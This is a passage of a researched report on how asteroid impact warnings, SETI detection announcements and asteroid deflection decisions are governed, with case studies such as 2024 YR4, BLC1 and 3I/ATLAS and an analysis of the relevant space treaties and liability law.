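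Even at the peak, the centres gave different probabilities, with JPL at 3.1%, ESA at 2.8% and NEODyS at 2.3%. JPL reached its figure after adding just two new positions, one from each of two telescopes. That same evening, a position from a third telescope brought it down to 2.5%. Borzych reports that the probability was below 1% by 20 February, while IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) gives the date as 21 February. IAWN kept checking until 24 February, when it sent the all-clear with a probability of 0.004%, or 1 in 26,000. UNOOSA passed this on to the member states as well.

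### Fires, holidays and missing radar

Most of what is publicly known about the weak points comes from Borzych, an Air Force colonel on a fellowship at NASA, who interviewed 36 specialists and went through 900 emails. NASA's planetary defence office commissioned the review, and most of the people he interviewed had taken part in the events. Those are reasons for caution about his conclusion that everyone followed the procedures, but he is candid about what went wrong.

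The wildfires forced JPL to close on 8 January, and its servers went down for the first time in decades. Farnocchia, the JPL analyst following 2024 YR4, kept working from his home in Idaho. A colleague in New Mexico got the systems running again, and another in South Dakota was available to help with the service that observatories use to point their telescopes. 150 JPL staff had lost their homes by the time the laboratory finished reopening on 27 January, the day the centres agreed on a 1% chance of impact.

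Borzych calls Farnocchia's contribution "critical but singular support". Few people can do these calculations, and training more is difficult. If Farnocchia had lived in Pasadena, the other two centres could still have produced a probability, so the warning was probably safe. JPL's contribution was less secure because it depended on one man having power and an internet connection.

The change of administration on 20 January caused a smaller problem. NASA had to find out who now held the posts on its contact list, and the new officials did not know the procedure. Borzych treats this as a minor difficulty, and it was, because the possible impact was eight years away. But checking the list once a year does little to help when the officials change a week before NASA needs to reach them.

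A radar measurement might have avoided the episode. Radar measures an asteroid's distance directly, which optical images do not, and one good measurement can greatly reduce the uncertainty. The Goldstone radar in California could have reached 2024 YR4 until about 29 December. Lance Benner, who uses it, estimated it could have measured the distance to within 1.5 km. But its three operators needed to know about the asteroid by 28 December, when nobody was yet sure it was important, and all three were away for the holidays. Borzych thinks success was unlikely even if someone had told them promptly.

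The much larger radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico could have observed the asteroid until about 2 January, but the telescope had collapsed in December 2020. Farnocchia calculated that Arecibo alone could have narrowed the asteroid's 2032 position to about 70,000 km by that date. Optical telescopes, with help from Webb, did not match that precision until May. Benner thinks that with Arecibo's observations, the asteroid would probably have dropped off the risk list before most people had heard of it.

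That assumes someone would have told Arecibo in time, which is doubtful. On 2 January the astronomer Cristina Thomas was observing with NASA's infrared telescope in Hawaii, which could still have seen 2024 YR4 that night. Because of a fault in the remote connection, she had to direct an operator at the site, and she asked for only the brightest objects. She did not know about 2024 YR4, which had been at level 1 for several days. The people who calculate orbits watch JPL's risk list closely, but those who measure an asteroid's size, spin and composition generally do not, and neither do the survey teams that find asteroids. The team in Chile that discovered 2024 YR4 learned only in mid-January that it had become important.

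### Telling the public

NASA and ESA tried to publish the same facts at the same time. ESA advised its partners to avoid speculation and to point out that a 1% chance of impact is also a 99% chance of a miss. NASA was slower because its online posts needed approval from higher up. A few news outlets took the delay to mean that NASA was not involved.

The two agencies were most cautious about maps. On 29 January Lindley Johnson, Fast's predecessor, asked outside organisations not to put the risk corridor online, although IAWN's notice that day listed the regions in words. NASA thought a map of the corridor misleads people when the probability of impact is 1%, because it leaves out the far longer stretch of space in which the asteroid would miss. But anyone could work out the corridor from public data, and an amateur published a fairly accurate map of it. A newspaper then redrew the map and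 wrongly extended the corridor over several more countries, and some smaller papers copied the mistake. An official map that included the stretch of space where the asteroid would miss might have given newspapers a better version to copy.

Borzych judges the public messaging a success. He cites a check of 70 major articles, which gave substantial credit to NASA, ESA and JPL. Whether reporters named the right organisations is weak evidence of what readers understood, and Borzych himself says journalists kept asking why the probability was changing. His case is stronger when he finds that most coverage reported the small probability accurately and that only a small fraction of stories were sensational or manipulated.

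### Which lessons were adopted

The first chance to try new procedures came on 25 April 2025, when another asteroid, 2025 FA22, reached Torino level 1. It fell back to 0 a few days later. This time an automatic alert went to IAWN's administrators and NASA's planetary defence office, in addition to the usual message from JPL. IAWN also opened a trial Slack channel for the object. When 2025 FA22 passed Earth that September at twice the Moon's distance, IAWN held a rehearsal in which observers treated it as a new discovery. The rehearsal had 130 participants and produced more than 28,000 observations, according to IAWN's *Summary* (2026) of a later meeting.

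Other groups made changes of their own:

- A team that measures the physical properties of near-Earth asteroids added objects at Torino level 1 and above to its alerts.
- The Minor Planet Center began setting up a committee to review observations from archived images, because one wrong position can distort an orbit.
- NASA corrected the addresses on its notification list.

An automatic alert at level 1 would have reached Thomas in time. It would have done little to help Goldstone, whose chance to observe the asteroid was ending just as JPL confirmed the level. To use radar on an asteroid like this one, IAWN would have to alert the operators within a day or so of discovery, on much weaker evidence of danger. Most of those alerts would be false alarms. In February 2025 the network was still discussing when a level 1 rating was "solid" enough to justify a call for observations.

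Some recommendations cost money or need someone else's consent. Borzych suggested more staff for NASA's office and a web page of basic facts that NASA could approve in advance. He also wanted guaranteed time on the Webb telescope to observe dangerous asteroids. The astronomers who observed 2024 YR4 with Webb had applied for time that its director grants case by case, and a separate request for a standing allocation failed.

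### A possible impact on the Moon

In mid-2025, 2024 YR4 still had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon, more than four times the warning threshold for an impact on Earth. Borzych notes that IAWN and NASA's planetary defence office "have no direction to monitor lunar impacts". No agreed procedure covered who should tell satellite operators or the planners of Moon landings, although de Wit and colleagues point out that an impact of this size could affect satellites around the Earth and people on or near the Moon.

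Ground-based telescopes could not see the asteroid again until June 2028, but a group of astronomers found two short periods in February 2026 when Webb might observe it against a sparse background of stars whose positions ESA's Gaia mission had measured very precisely. NASA compared the asteroid's brightness at the time to that of an almond at the distance of the Moon. The images showed that it will miss the Moon's centre by about 22,900 km, plus or minus 800 km. NASA ruled out a lunar impact on 5 March, as The Asteroid News reported in *JWST Observations Rule Out Lunar Impact by 2024 YR4*.

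The question was answered more than two years early because some astronomers took the initiative and Webb's director gave them observing time. IAWN's steering committee happened to be meeting in Vienna on the day of the second set of images. It decided that IAWN will track asteroids that might hit the Moon and publish what it knows on its website and in its reports to the UN. Such cases need no formal alert, the committee decided, though one that threatened people might rise "to a higher level". It did not set a probability threshold for that exception or say who would be notified. Somebody will have to settle those details, because crews are due to work on and around the Moon.

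### More telescopes, more alerts

By July 2026 the two notices about 2024 YR4 were still the only ones on IAWN's website. Specialists expect more notices as discoveries rise tenfold, mostly through the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile and NASA's NEO Surveyor, a space telescope due for launch no earlier than September 2027. In October 2025 the head of the Minor Planet Center was preparing for hundreds of thousands of observations a night from Rubin alone.

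It is harder to predict how many of the new asteroids will look dangerous. The experts Borzych consulted estimated anywhere from several level 1 cases a year to one a month, compared with two or three a year now. Better telescopes also help astronomers rule out false alarms sooner. NEO Surveyor would probably have found 2024 YR4 a month or two earlier and could have tracked it for a few weeks longer. The extra position measurements might have ruled out an Earth impact before the probability approached 1%. Discoveries could therefore increase tenfold while UN warnings increase much less.

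Warnings about the smallest asteroids are the most likely to multiply. IAWN and SMPAG justified the 1% threshold partly by arguing that impact probabilities that high are rare. They are rare for asteroids the size of 2024 YR4, but the threshold applies to objects as small as 10 metres. If surveys could find all the 10-metre asteroids years ahead, UNOOSA would have to send about ten warnings a year to 193 governments, nearly all of them followed by an all-clear.

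Surveys are far from finding all the small asteroids, so IAWN has time to reconsider the size limit for its warnings. Raising it to 20 metres, which IAWN already recommends as the limit for preparations on the ground, would remove most of the warnings about small objects. But IAWN would then not warn about some objects that could break windows or drop fragments on a town. It could also keep the current limit and send a simpler notice for small objects, without the full sequence of calls and circulars. Either way, the work would fall on the small staff of NASA's planetary defence office and on the Minor Planet Center, which does not have enough people to operate around the clock.

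## How SETI researchers check and announce a detection

SETI researchers' rules depend on who has checked the evidence and whether those people agree, because the researchers have no calculated probability that could trigger a warning. The International Academy of Astronautics published the current rules in June 2026 as the *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, a four-page text with eight principles.

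### From candidate to announcement

Anyone who finds a possible technosignature should first try to verify it with other investigators. Ideally, several observatories run by more than one organisation examine it independently, with different instruments and methods. This could take a long time and might be inconclusive.

During the checks, the discoverers have "no obligation to disclose verification efforts". They may still have to speak if rumours spread, and they should label any speculation as such. If a candidate they have already reported turns out not to be extraterrestrial, they should promptly say so.

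Under the rules, a detection is confirmed when the other investigators involved agree that it is due to extraterrestrial intelligence and the discoverers judge the degree of certainty to be credible. The rules set no numerical threshold for that certainty, and the discoverers largely choose the other investigators, so a team could comply and still announce too early.

After confirmation, the discoverers or their institution should promptly inform the public, other scientists and the UN Secretary-General, and should have the chance to make the first announcement. They should also send a peer-reviewed report, including the underlying data, to a list of bodies that includes the International Astronomical Union and UNOOSA. It is unclear from the text whether the announcement must wait for peer review, which can take months. Cooper and Hanks assume that the review comes first.

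The data and analysis code should go into at least two archives in different parts of the world, with tamper-proof records. If the data were lost and the signal never returned, people could later dismiss the discovery as a hoax. For a radio signal, the discoverers should also seek international agreement to keep its frequency clear of human transmissions.

The protections for researchers are new. Individual scientists may refuse to deal with the media, as long as they try to ensure that their institution keeps the public informed. Institutions should protect their researchers' safety and careers. In its press release, the International Academy of Astronautics (2026) cites harassment and doxxing (publishing someone's private details) as reasons for these protections.

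Once a detection is confirmed, a Post-Detection Sub-Committee is supposed to advise on its wider implications and help explain it to the public. Its members should include lawyers, ethicists and social scientists as well as astronomers. An earlier version existed by 2004. Norris wrote in *The SETI Post-Detection Committee* (2004) that this group would not investigate claims itself and would become involved only after a recognised scientific institution had supported one. The group later lapsed, and in June 2026 the Academy was about to set up its successor.

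The SETI Post-Detection Hub at the University of St Andrews in Scotland, founded in late 2022, had about 50 people from many disciplines in August 2025. They study how a detection might affect society and who should govern the response. The Declaration gives the Hub no role in verifying or announcing a detection.

### What changed between 1989 and 2026

The first version of the SETI detection protocol was the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning Activities Following the Detection of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1989). Its main purpose was to prevent premature claims. That year, the Christian Science Monitor's *Averting `E.T.' Fraud* warned that publicity-seekers could exploit a false alarm and that enthusiasts could embarrass the whole field. The SETI Institute's *Protocols for an ETI Signal Detection* contains the second version, from 2010.

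| | 1989 | 2010 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hears first | All other parties to the declaration, and the discoverer's national authorities | Investigators who help with the checks | Investigators who help with the checks |
| During the checks | No public announcement | No duty to disclose, no "premature disclosures", honest answers to the press | No duty to disclose, but updates may be needed to dispel rumours |
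| If the claim fails | Discoverer may publish it as an unknown phenomenon | Not specified | Prompt public correction of any candidate already reported |
| After confirmation | Astronomers worldwide, the UN Secretary-General, seven scientific and technical bodies and the public | The public, scientists, the Secretary-General and the International Astronomical Union | The public, scientists and the Secretary-General, then a peer-reviewed report to a longer list of bodies |
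| Storage of data | Permanent | Permanent | At least two archives in different places |
| Safety of researchers | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Institutions should protect them |
| Signatories | Yes | Yes | None |

The 1989 text required a discoverer to tell the other search groups before the public, so that those groups could look for the signal themselves, and then to send word through the telegram service that astronomers used for urgent discoveries. By 2010 the internet had made this arrangement outdated. The SETI League (2010), an association of amateur and professional searchers that was the first to sign the new version, welcomed it for that reason. But the revisers also removed the duties to alert every other group and to inform national authorities, and neither duty has been restored.

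The latest revision of the post-detection rules took four years. Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025) explain in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* that the 2010 text was written mainly for radio searches and predated today's social media and AI. Their task group, set up in 2022, widened the rules to cover all technosignatures, including artefacts. It also dropped signatories because it regarded the rules as the shared responsibility of everyone in the field.

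The SETI committee argued over whether the rules should cover UFOs. Most members opposed this because they did not consider claims about UFOs scientifically rigorous (Cooper 2026, *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI*). Garrett, the committee's chair, settled the matter by limiting the rules to phenomena more than 100 km above the ground.

In August 2025 the task group invited more than 350 people to comment, including space lawyers and early-career researchers, and received 30 responses. The Academy therefore overstates participation when its press release says the update "involved more than 350 SETI researchers and practitioners". Of the 27 people who rated the draft, over 70% gave it at least 8 out of 10. About 15% of the committee's members had commented in an earlier internal round. Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2026), in *A new version of the SETI protocols*, report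 that the committee approved the final text by a large majority of those voting in December 2025 and January 2026. The Academy's trustees then adopted it. The people who wrote and voted on the rules clearly support them, but the consultation is weak evidence of what the rest of the field thinks.

### Green Bank, 1997

In the summer of 1997, the SETI Institute, a private research organisation in California, picked up a promising signal one evening with a 43-metre radio telescope at Green Bank, West Virginia, which it had been using for only a few weeks. The signal was narrowband, meaning that its energy was confined to a tiny range of frequencies, and only transmitters are known to produce such signals. It also passed the standard test for interference. It disappeared when the astronomers pointed the telescope away from the target star and returned when they pointed it back. They repeated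 this test for hours.

Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the institute, recalls the night in Smithsonian magazine's *Aliens on Line 1*. The team normally checked signals with a second antenna in Georgia, but it had been out of service for several days. As the star sank towards the horizon, they considered asking an observatory in Europe or Australia to take over, but decided they were not confident enough to do so. Some of them used the break to read the 1989 Declaration.

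By mid-morning a New York Times reporter had heard about the signal and telephoned. Shostak confirmed that the team was checking a candidate and asked the reporter to call back in three hours. By then a colleague, John Dreher, had traced the signal to SOHO, a spacecraft that observes the Sun. SOHO happened to line up with the telescope in a way that made its signal look like one from a distant source.

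Shostak concluded that the rules "aren't particularly useful in real life". He argued that scientists would check a signal anyway, and that the public would hear about any good candidate long before the checks were finished. He has proved largely right about the public, but his claim about checking overlooks the call that the team decided not to make. The 1989 rules required discoverers to alert other observatories once they believed they had a detection, but they needed another observatory's help to decide whether to believe it. A rule that called for outside help earlier might have ended the alarm that night.

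### BLC1, 2019 to 2021

On 29 April 2019 astronomers at the Parkes radio telescope in Australia were watching Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, for flares. Breakthrough Listen, a privately funded search programme, kept the data to look for technosignatures later. The data contained more than four million signals, according to Scientific American. Nobody noticed anything odd until late October 2020, when Shane Smith, an undergraduate intern, found a narrowband signal near 982 megahertz that had lasted about five hours.

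Smith's mentor posted a plot of the signal in the group's Slack channel. Sofia Sheikh, who volunteered to lead the analysis, recounts in *The blc1 signal is not alien* that for once nobody could explain it. The group called it BLC1, for "Breakthrough Listen Candidate 1". In November they observed the star on three more days with the same telescope and found nothing.

The Guardian published the story on 18 December, about seven weeks after the discovery. According to the SETI Institute, one of the programme's scientists had leaked it. The leak broke the rule against premature disclosure in the 2010 rules, which were then in force. The rest of the team followed the rule about answering the press honestly. In Scientific American's *Alien Hunters Discover Mysterious Signal from Proxima Centauri*, they said that they could not yet explain the signal and that it had not reappeared. Pete Worden,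 who ran the parent organisation, put the chance of a human cause at about 99.9%.

The explanation took most of another year. Sheikh, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1*, first compared the signal's frequency drift with the drift expected from cars, aircraft, satellites and space probes, and found no match. The team then searched the rest of the data for similar signals. They found five faint ones on other days at almost the same frequency, and at least three of these were still there when the telescope pointed away from its target. Data from the day of the detection also contained 63 signals at other frequencies, all certainly interference, with the same drift pattern or its mirror image.

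The gaps between BLC1 and three of its lookalikes were whole multiples of 2.000004 megahertz, a frequency typical of the clocks in digital electronics. Signals that mix in a device can produce unintended copies at new frequencies, and BLC1 was almost certainly one of these copies. The team ruled out Proxima Centauri as the source without identifying the device.

The standard test had failed again, for a different reason. The astronomers had been looking for flares, so they observed the star for 30 minutes at a time and other points in the sky for only five. This made the comparison about three times less sensitive, though still good enough to detect a steady signal. The interference also happened to fade whenever the telescope turned away. That is unlikely for any one signal, but a search through millions will tend to pick out the one that looks most like a transmission from a star.

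BLC1 also exposed a gap in the rule about independent verification. By the time Smith found the signal, it was a year and a half old, and no other observatory could check it. The team used archived data from the same telescope to settle what the signal was. They then released their data and code, along with a ten-step checklist that starts with checking that the equipment worked and ends with observing the target again on several instruments. They also recommended that two observatories watch a target at the same time whenever possible. Parkes and the MeerKAT telescope in South Africa could do this for Proxima Centauri for about four and a half hours a day.

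Long delays can occur even without a leak. In May 2015 Russian astronomers recorded a strange radio signal from the direction of the star HD 164595. They detected the signal only once in 39 observations of the star, and spent about a year estimating the noise in their measurements. According to Smithsonian magazine, they emailed other SETI researchers about it only in 2016. The 1989 text would have required them to tell the other groups promptly if they believed they had found something, but the 2010 text did not.

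### 3I/ATLAS, 2025

The third case began with an object instead of a signal, and almost all the information about it was public from the start. On 1 July 2025, a survey telescope in Chile discovered 3I/ATLAS, the third known interstellar object to enter the Solar System. The SETI Institute was observing it with the Allen Telescope Array in California within about 23 hours of the first report.

That search shows how much interference astronomers have to remove. In *A Search for Radio Technosignatures from Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS*, Sheikh, Garcia Lopez and colleagues (2025) report recording nearly 74 million narrowband signals in 7.25 hours. They discarded crowded frequencies, which left about 11 million signals, and then discarded signals whose drift did not fit the object's motion, which left about 2 million. Software compared each of these with a second beam pointed slightly to one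 side and selected 211 for people to inspect, all of which were interference. The search would have detected any transmitter on the object that was active at the time and above a minimum power, which ranged from 10 to 110 watts depending on the frequency.

The idea that the object might be an alien spacecraft, possibly a hostile one, came from Hibberd, Crowl and Loeb (2025), who posted *Is the Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS Alien Technology?* the same month. They called the paper "largely a pedagogical exercise" and did not necessarily endorse the idea, so they would have met the later rule about labelling speculation. They argued that the subject deserved attention partly because the consequences would be dire if the idea were true.

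Much of their case relied on coincidences in the orbit. They calculated a chance of at most 0.005% that an object on this path would pass as close to Venus, Mars and Jupiter as 3I/ATLAS did. But they chose those planets after seeing the orbit, and almost any path through the Solar System has some feature that would have been unlikely in advance. They also pointed to the absence of gas around the object, but by August *Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects* (2025) could cite several observations of a faint cloud and tail, which strongly supported the conclusion that 3I/ATLAS was a comet.

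Speculation nevertheless grew in the autumn. NASA published nothing about the object for more than a month because of a US government shutdown. Meanwhile, celebrities and conspiracy theorists spread the idea that it was an alien spacecraft, according to National Geographic's *We caught a view of an interstellar comet from Mars*. At a NASA press conference on 19 November, the agency's associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, said the object was a comet. On 18 December, the day before the comet's closest approach to Earth, Jacobson-Bell, Croft and colleagues (2025) found no transmitter stronger than a tenth of a watt, as reported in *Breakthrough Listen Observations of 3I/ATLAS with the Green Bank Telescope*.

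The verification rules did not help because there was no candidate signal to verify. Under the relevant provision of the 2026 text, institutions should give accurate and timely information, but a SETI committee cannot keep a government agency open to do so. Radio searches alone could not have settled whether the object was an artefact, since an artefact might not transmit. Astronomers identified the object as a comet from its gas and dust.

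In *Protocol for Contact with Extraterrestrial Equipment*, Loeb (2021) argued that the existing rules assumed signals from distant stars, where any exchange would take years, and that an object inside the Solar System could require immediate decisions. The 2026 Declaration covers such objects but applies the same procedure to them as to radio signals.

### Would secrecy be safer?

Shostak noted that no officials came to the door in 1997 and nobody called from the Pentagon or the White House. Kenneth Wisian and John Traphagan doubted that governments would stay so calm if a detection were real, and argued in 2020 that states would compete to monopolise contact. They reasoned that even knowledge that seemed trivial to the aliens might allow one country to dominate the world, and that only about a dozen radio observatories could receive or answer a signal from another star. Governments' belief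 that a monopoly was possible could be enough to start a conflict, even if the belief was wrong. Wisian and Traphagan therefore wanted observatories to adopt security like that of nuclear power plants, with guarded perimeters, links to the police, and protection for scientists and their families.

Wright, Haramia and Swiney (2022), in *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program*, reply that a monopoly would be very hard to achieve. Observatories are expensive because they can search the whole sky at many frequencies. Once a signal's position and frequency are known, a much simpler dish, costing between tens of thousands and millions of dollars, can usually receive it. Any conversation would also be slow, which would give rivals plenty of time to build their own receivers. A reply from the nearest star would take at least eight years to arrive, and most of the stars that SETI researchers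 observe are more than 200 light years away.

Wright and colleagues also doubt that a message would give anyone a sudden advantage, just as medieval scholars could have done nothing with a textbook on nuclear weapons because they lacked the physics and the industry. Heavy security could cause the conflict it was meant to prevent, since other countries might take guarded telescopes as a sign that astronomers had found something. Wright and colleagues would instead publish raw data as soon as technically possible and explain to officials why a monopoly would not work. They agree that individual scientists may need protection.

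Wright and colleagues' argument is most convincing for a signal that continues or repeats, and weaker for one that stops. Only Parkes recorded BLC1, so if it had been a real message, whoever controlled the recording would have controlled everything there was to learn from it. Publishing the data would end that monopoly, but only if the people holding the data were free to publish. Wright and colleagues also accept that a government might act on a mistaken belief in a monopoly, and nobody has tested whether briefing officials would prevent this.

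The false alarms are evidence that a detection would be hard to keep secret. News of the 1997 signal got out within a day and news of BLC1 within two months, although neither team had good reason to think it had found aliens. A confirmed detection would involve more people and be far more newsworthy. Guarding the telescopes would not have prevented either leak, because the information came from people who already knew about the signals.

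The 2026 Declaration is closer to Wright and colleagues' position, but it lets discoverers keep their data private until they have confirmed the detection. Even after confirmation, some SETI researchers would make one exception to openness by withholding the signal's location in the sky, so that nobody could send an unauthorised reply. The Declaration also opposes such replies.

### Rules without a regulator

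The Declaration is voluntary and does not bind states, so its influence depends on researchers knowing about it and caring what their colleagues think. That may be enough among SETI specialists, but Garrett thinks a discovery is more likely to come from an astronomer who was looking for something else. Few astronomers outside the field know the rules, and one who made a discovery might announce it on social media before anyone had checked it.

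Governments have made no matching commitment. The Declaration names the Secretary-General as a recipient of the report but, unlike the procedure for asteroid warnings, does not specify what should happen to it next.

All three cases ended before confirmation, so they tested only the rules on checking evidence and dealing with the press. No discoverer has yet had to report to the Secretary-General, ask for a frequency to be protected or call on the Post-Detection Sub-Committee.

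## Who may deflect an asteroid or answer a signal

Space agencies know whom to warn about an asteroid, and SETI researchers know whom to tell about a detection, but it is much less clear who may act next. A handful of countries could deflect an asteroid, and anyone with a powerful enough transmitter could answer a signal. Like AI developers, they can act in ways that affect everyone, and no organisation has a permanent responsibility to approve or forbid such actions.

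### Advice without authority

Governments, not SMPAG, would decide whether to deflect an asteroid. SMPAG would propose missions, and governments would choose among them alone, in a coalition or through the UN, according to Byers and Boley (2023) in *Planetary Defence*. SMPAG's member agencies do not need its permission to launch. The group normally meets only twice a year, for a few days each time, according to Johnson (2025) in *Security, policy, and legal challenges of planetary defense*.

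In 2008 the Association of Space Explorers, an organisation of astronauts, submitted a report to the UN proposing a body with more authority. *Decision Program on Asteroid Threat Mitigation* (Schweickart, 2008) describes the report as a programme for organising an international response. According to EarthSky, the astronauts asked for a warning network, a group to plan missions and a group to oversee any deflection. Slides in UNOOSA's files show that they wanted the Security Council to have the final say. The UN approved the first two bodies in 2013, and they became IAWN and SMPAG, but nobody has set up the third.

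SMPAG recruited a group of lawyers and technical experts in 2016 to work out what existing law allows. They finished their main report in April 2020, and SMPAG (2021) gave a UN subcommittee a summary. The experts wrote in their own names and called several of their conclusions tentative, because there is hardly any government practice in this area to go by. A legal group continues to advise SMPAG under its *Terms of Reference* (2023).

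### What the treaties allow

No rule of international law directly forbids a country from deflecting an asteroid on its own. Legal problems arise if it uses nuclear explosives or if the attempt damages other countries.

| Treaty | Rule | Consequence for a deflection mission |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | No nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space or under water | Members, including the United States, Russia, Britain and India, may not use a nuclear device; China and France never joined |
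| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | No nuclear weapons in Earth orbit, on celestial bodies or stationed elsewhere in space | No country may keep one ready in orbit; lawyers disagree about launching one straight at an asteroid |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | Countries without nuclear weapons may not acquire or control nuclear explosives | Fewer countries could share in a nuclear mission |
| Liability Convention, 1972 | A launching country pays for damage its spacecraft causes on Earth, even if it took every care | It might have to pay if the asteroid hits somewhere else |

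Nuclear devices matter because they may be the only option for some asteroids. Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin report in *Enabling planetary defense* that most specialists take this view of objects more than 2 km wide or found at short notice, though they think fast penetrating projectiles could eventually deal with some of the late discoveries.

Lawyers disagree over whether a nuclear device for use against an asteroid is a "weapon" under the Outer Space Treaty. SMPAG's legal group concluded that it is, because someone could also use it against a country. Byers and Boley find this unconvincing, since people don't regard a kitchen knife as a weapon unless someone wields it with hostile intent. The lawyer James Green accepts that the device is a weapon but thinks the treaty permits launching it directly at an asteroid. Both superpowers wanted to keep missiles that pass through space on the way to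 a target, so the treaty they negotiated bans stationing weapons in space but not sending them through it.

This argument hardly matters for members of the test-ban treaty, which covers "any other nuclear explosion" as well as tests. The negotiators added those words to stop countries from claiming a peaceful purpose. Kendal and colleagues still see some room for an exception because, they argue, the treaty was meant to keep radioactivity out of the human environment, which an explosion in deep space would not affect. This reading is hard to reconcile with the treaty's text, which names outer space without any limit on distance.

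Byers and Boley go further and argue that the ban has become customary law, which would bind China and France too. Neither country has tested a nuclear weapon in space, but they may have held back out of prudence rather than legal obligation. Starfish Prime, an American nuclear explosion 400 km above the Pacific in 1962, cut off electricity in Hawaii and disabled six satellites, including a British and a Soviet one.

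A country that broke the ban to stop an asteroid could plead necessity. It would have to show that it faced a grave and imminent peril, had no other way to prevent it, and did not seriously harm another country's essential interests. In a 2017 exercise, several countries exploded a simulated nuclear device near an invented asteroid without first trying to ram it. The explosion worked, but Byers and Boley judge that it would almost certainly have been illegal, since the players had not shown that it was the only way. Consent is another possible defence. A country that requests or supports a mission gives up its right to object, but countries that stay silent keep theirs.

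The UN Security Council could remove most of these obstacles. Once it declares a threat to the peace, it can authorise what other treaties forbid, because obligations under the UN Charter take precedence. It could probably treat an asteroid as such a threat, since it used the same powers in 2010 to send 680 police officers to Haiti after an earthquake. It could also release countries from liability for acting. A resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States. The General Assembly has no vetoes but can only recommend, so its support would mainly serve as a record of which countries had consented.

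SMPAG's legal group found that a country should try to protect its own people as far as its resources allow, but has no duty to help others. Byers and Boley think the group overlooked a general duty to rescue, which appears in the law of the sea and in many national legal codes. In their view, this duty would apply to a country that already had a deflection spacecraft ready, but would not require a country to build one for another's benefit. No country currently has such a spacecraft ready.

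### When a deflection moves the impact

A failed deflection could leave the asteroid on course for Earth but move the place where it lands. A spacecraft that rams an asteroid along its direction of travel slightly changes the asteroid's speed, and therefore how long it takes to orbit the Sun. The resulting shift along its path grows with every orbit, and is roughly three times the change in speed multiplied by the time since the push.

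NASA tried the method in September 2022, when its DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide, and changed its speed by about 2.7 millimetres per second. A push of that strength would shift an asteroid by about 2,600 km over ten years. An asteroid heading for the middle of the Earth's disc would have to shift by somewhat more than the Earth's radius of nearly 6,400 km to miss, because Earth's gravity would pull it in. A single hit like DART's would therefore not prevent the impact. In the simplest geometry, it would move the point of impact by about the distance from New York to Denver.

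Speeding the asteroid up moves its impact point one way along the risk corridor, and slowing it down moves it the other way. If the deflection only partly succeeds, the asteroid could hit a country between the original impact point and the edge of the Earth's disc on the side planners chose. The former astronaut Rusty Schweickart said at a news conference covered by Fox News that "the question is, which way do you move" the asteroid. He warned that a failure halfway through could bring havoc to a nation that had not been at risk.

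In a 2019 exercise, players had to respond to an invented asteroid, 140 to 220 metres wide, that was heading for Denver. Five space agencies launched six spacecraft to ram it, and three reached it. They diverted most of the asteroid, but a 60-metre fragment broke off and headed for New York. The players had argued about sending a nuclear device as a back-up but failed to agree in time. Because both cities are American, the players did not have to settle what one country owes another.

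Now suppose that the asteroid is certain to hit country Y, and that country A can launch a mission with a 90% chance of making it miss Earth, a 5% chance of doing nothing and a 5% chance of moving the impact to country X. If an impact would kill as many people in X as in Y, the mission cuts the expected number of deaths by 90%, but it also raises X's risk from zero to 5% without X's agreement.

Y's consent does not help A here, because Y can give up only its own rights. If the mission uses a nuclear device, A will want to plead necessity, and the outcome depends on how strictly lawyers read the condition about harm to other countries. The legal group holds in its full report that those who deflect an asteroid must ensure that it does not hit another country. Byers and Boley object that nobody could ensure this, and would ask only that A do everything practicable. A might meet that test, but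 with a 5% chance of hitting X it could not meet the legal group's.

If the asteroid does hit X, A may have to pay for the damage however careful it was. The Liability Convention covers damage that a spacecraft causes, but here the asteroid would do the damage after the spacecraft had moved it. SMPAG's lawyers think that moving the asteroid would ordinarily be enough to make A liable, while Kendal and colleagues consider it unclear. The convention's drafters were thinking of falling rockets, and Johnson finds it implausible that anyone would apply it so rigidly to a failed rescue. The damage could also cost more than any country can pay.

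International law therefore discourages A from helping. A owes Y nothing if it does nothing, and owes nothing for a careful forecast that turns out wrong, but it risks ruinous claims if it tries to help. Johnson would shield countries that act in good faith from such claims, which would remove the deterrent but leave X to bear the harm caused by rescuing Y. The shield would be fairer if many countries paid into a compensation fund. Because money would not replace the dead, X would also have a strong claim to evacuation assistance and to a say in which way to push the asteroid.

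Countries would find it easier to agree on such terms before they know which of them will be X and which will be Y. While the risk corridor still crosses a dozen countries, any of them might need a deflection mission or be harmed by one. Once astronomers have narrowed the impact to Y, X has strong reason to oppose a mission that it would have supported a year earlier. X might even claim a right to attack A's launch site in self-defence. Byers and Boley raise this possibility but consider it unlikely, because building the spacecraft would leave time to negotiate.

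### Who should give permission

Some writers want countries to agree on the rules now. Kendal and colleagues propose an agreement with enforceable duties and looser aims, open to companies as well as governments. They think the public saw only "the activation of a plan to make a plan" during the 2024 YR4 episode. Byers and Boley want civilian space agencies from several countries to lead any mission, using the safest method that time allows. They worry that military leaders would resort to force too early. SMPAG's lawyers suggested a more modest step, a decision template that governments could quickly adapt to a particular asteroid.

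The main difficulty is getting governments to act. An impact is unlikely during any one politician's term of office, and even SMPAG postponed mission planning in February 2025 although a real asteroid was above its threshold. Kendal and colleagues warn that amending the Outer Space Treaty could also do damage, because countries might use the occasion to demand unrelated changes.

Others would rely on the Security Council. *Exoatmospheric Plowshares*, a law article about nuclear deflection, treats Council action as the best way to resolve the conflict between the arms-control treaties and the need to stop an asteroid. One permanent member could veto a mission that the rest of the world wanted, but Byers and Boley reply that a veto might also stop a reckless one. All five permanent members have nuclear weapons, so a nuclear mission without the Council's approval would probably mean that one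 of them had acted despite another's open opposition.

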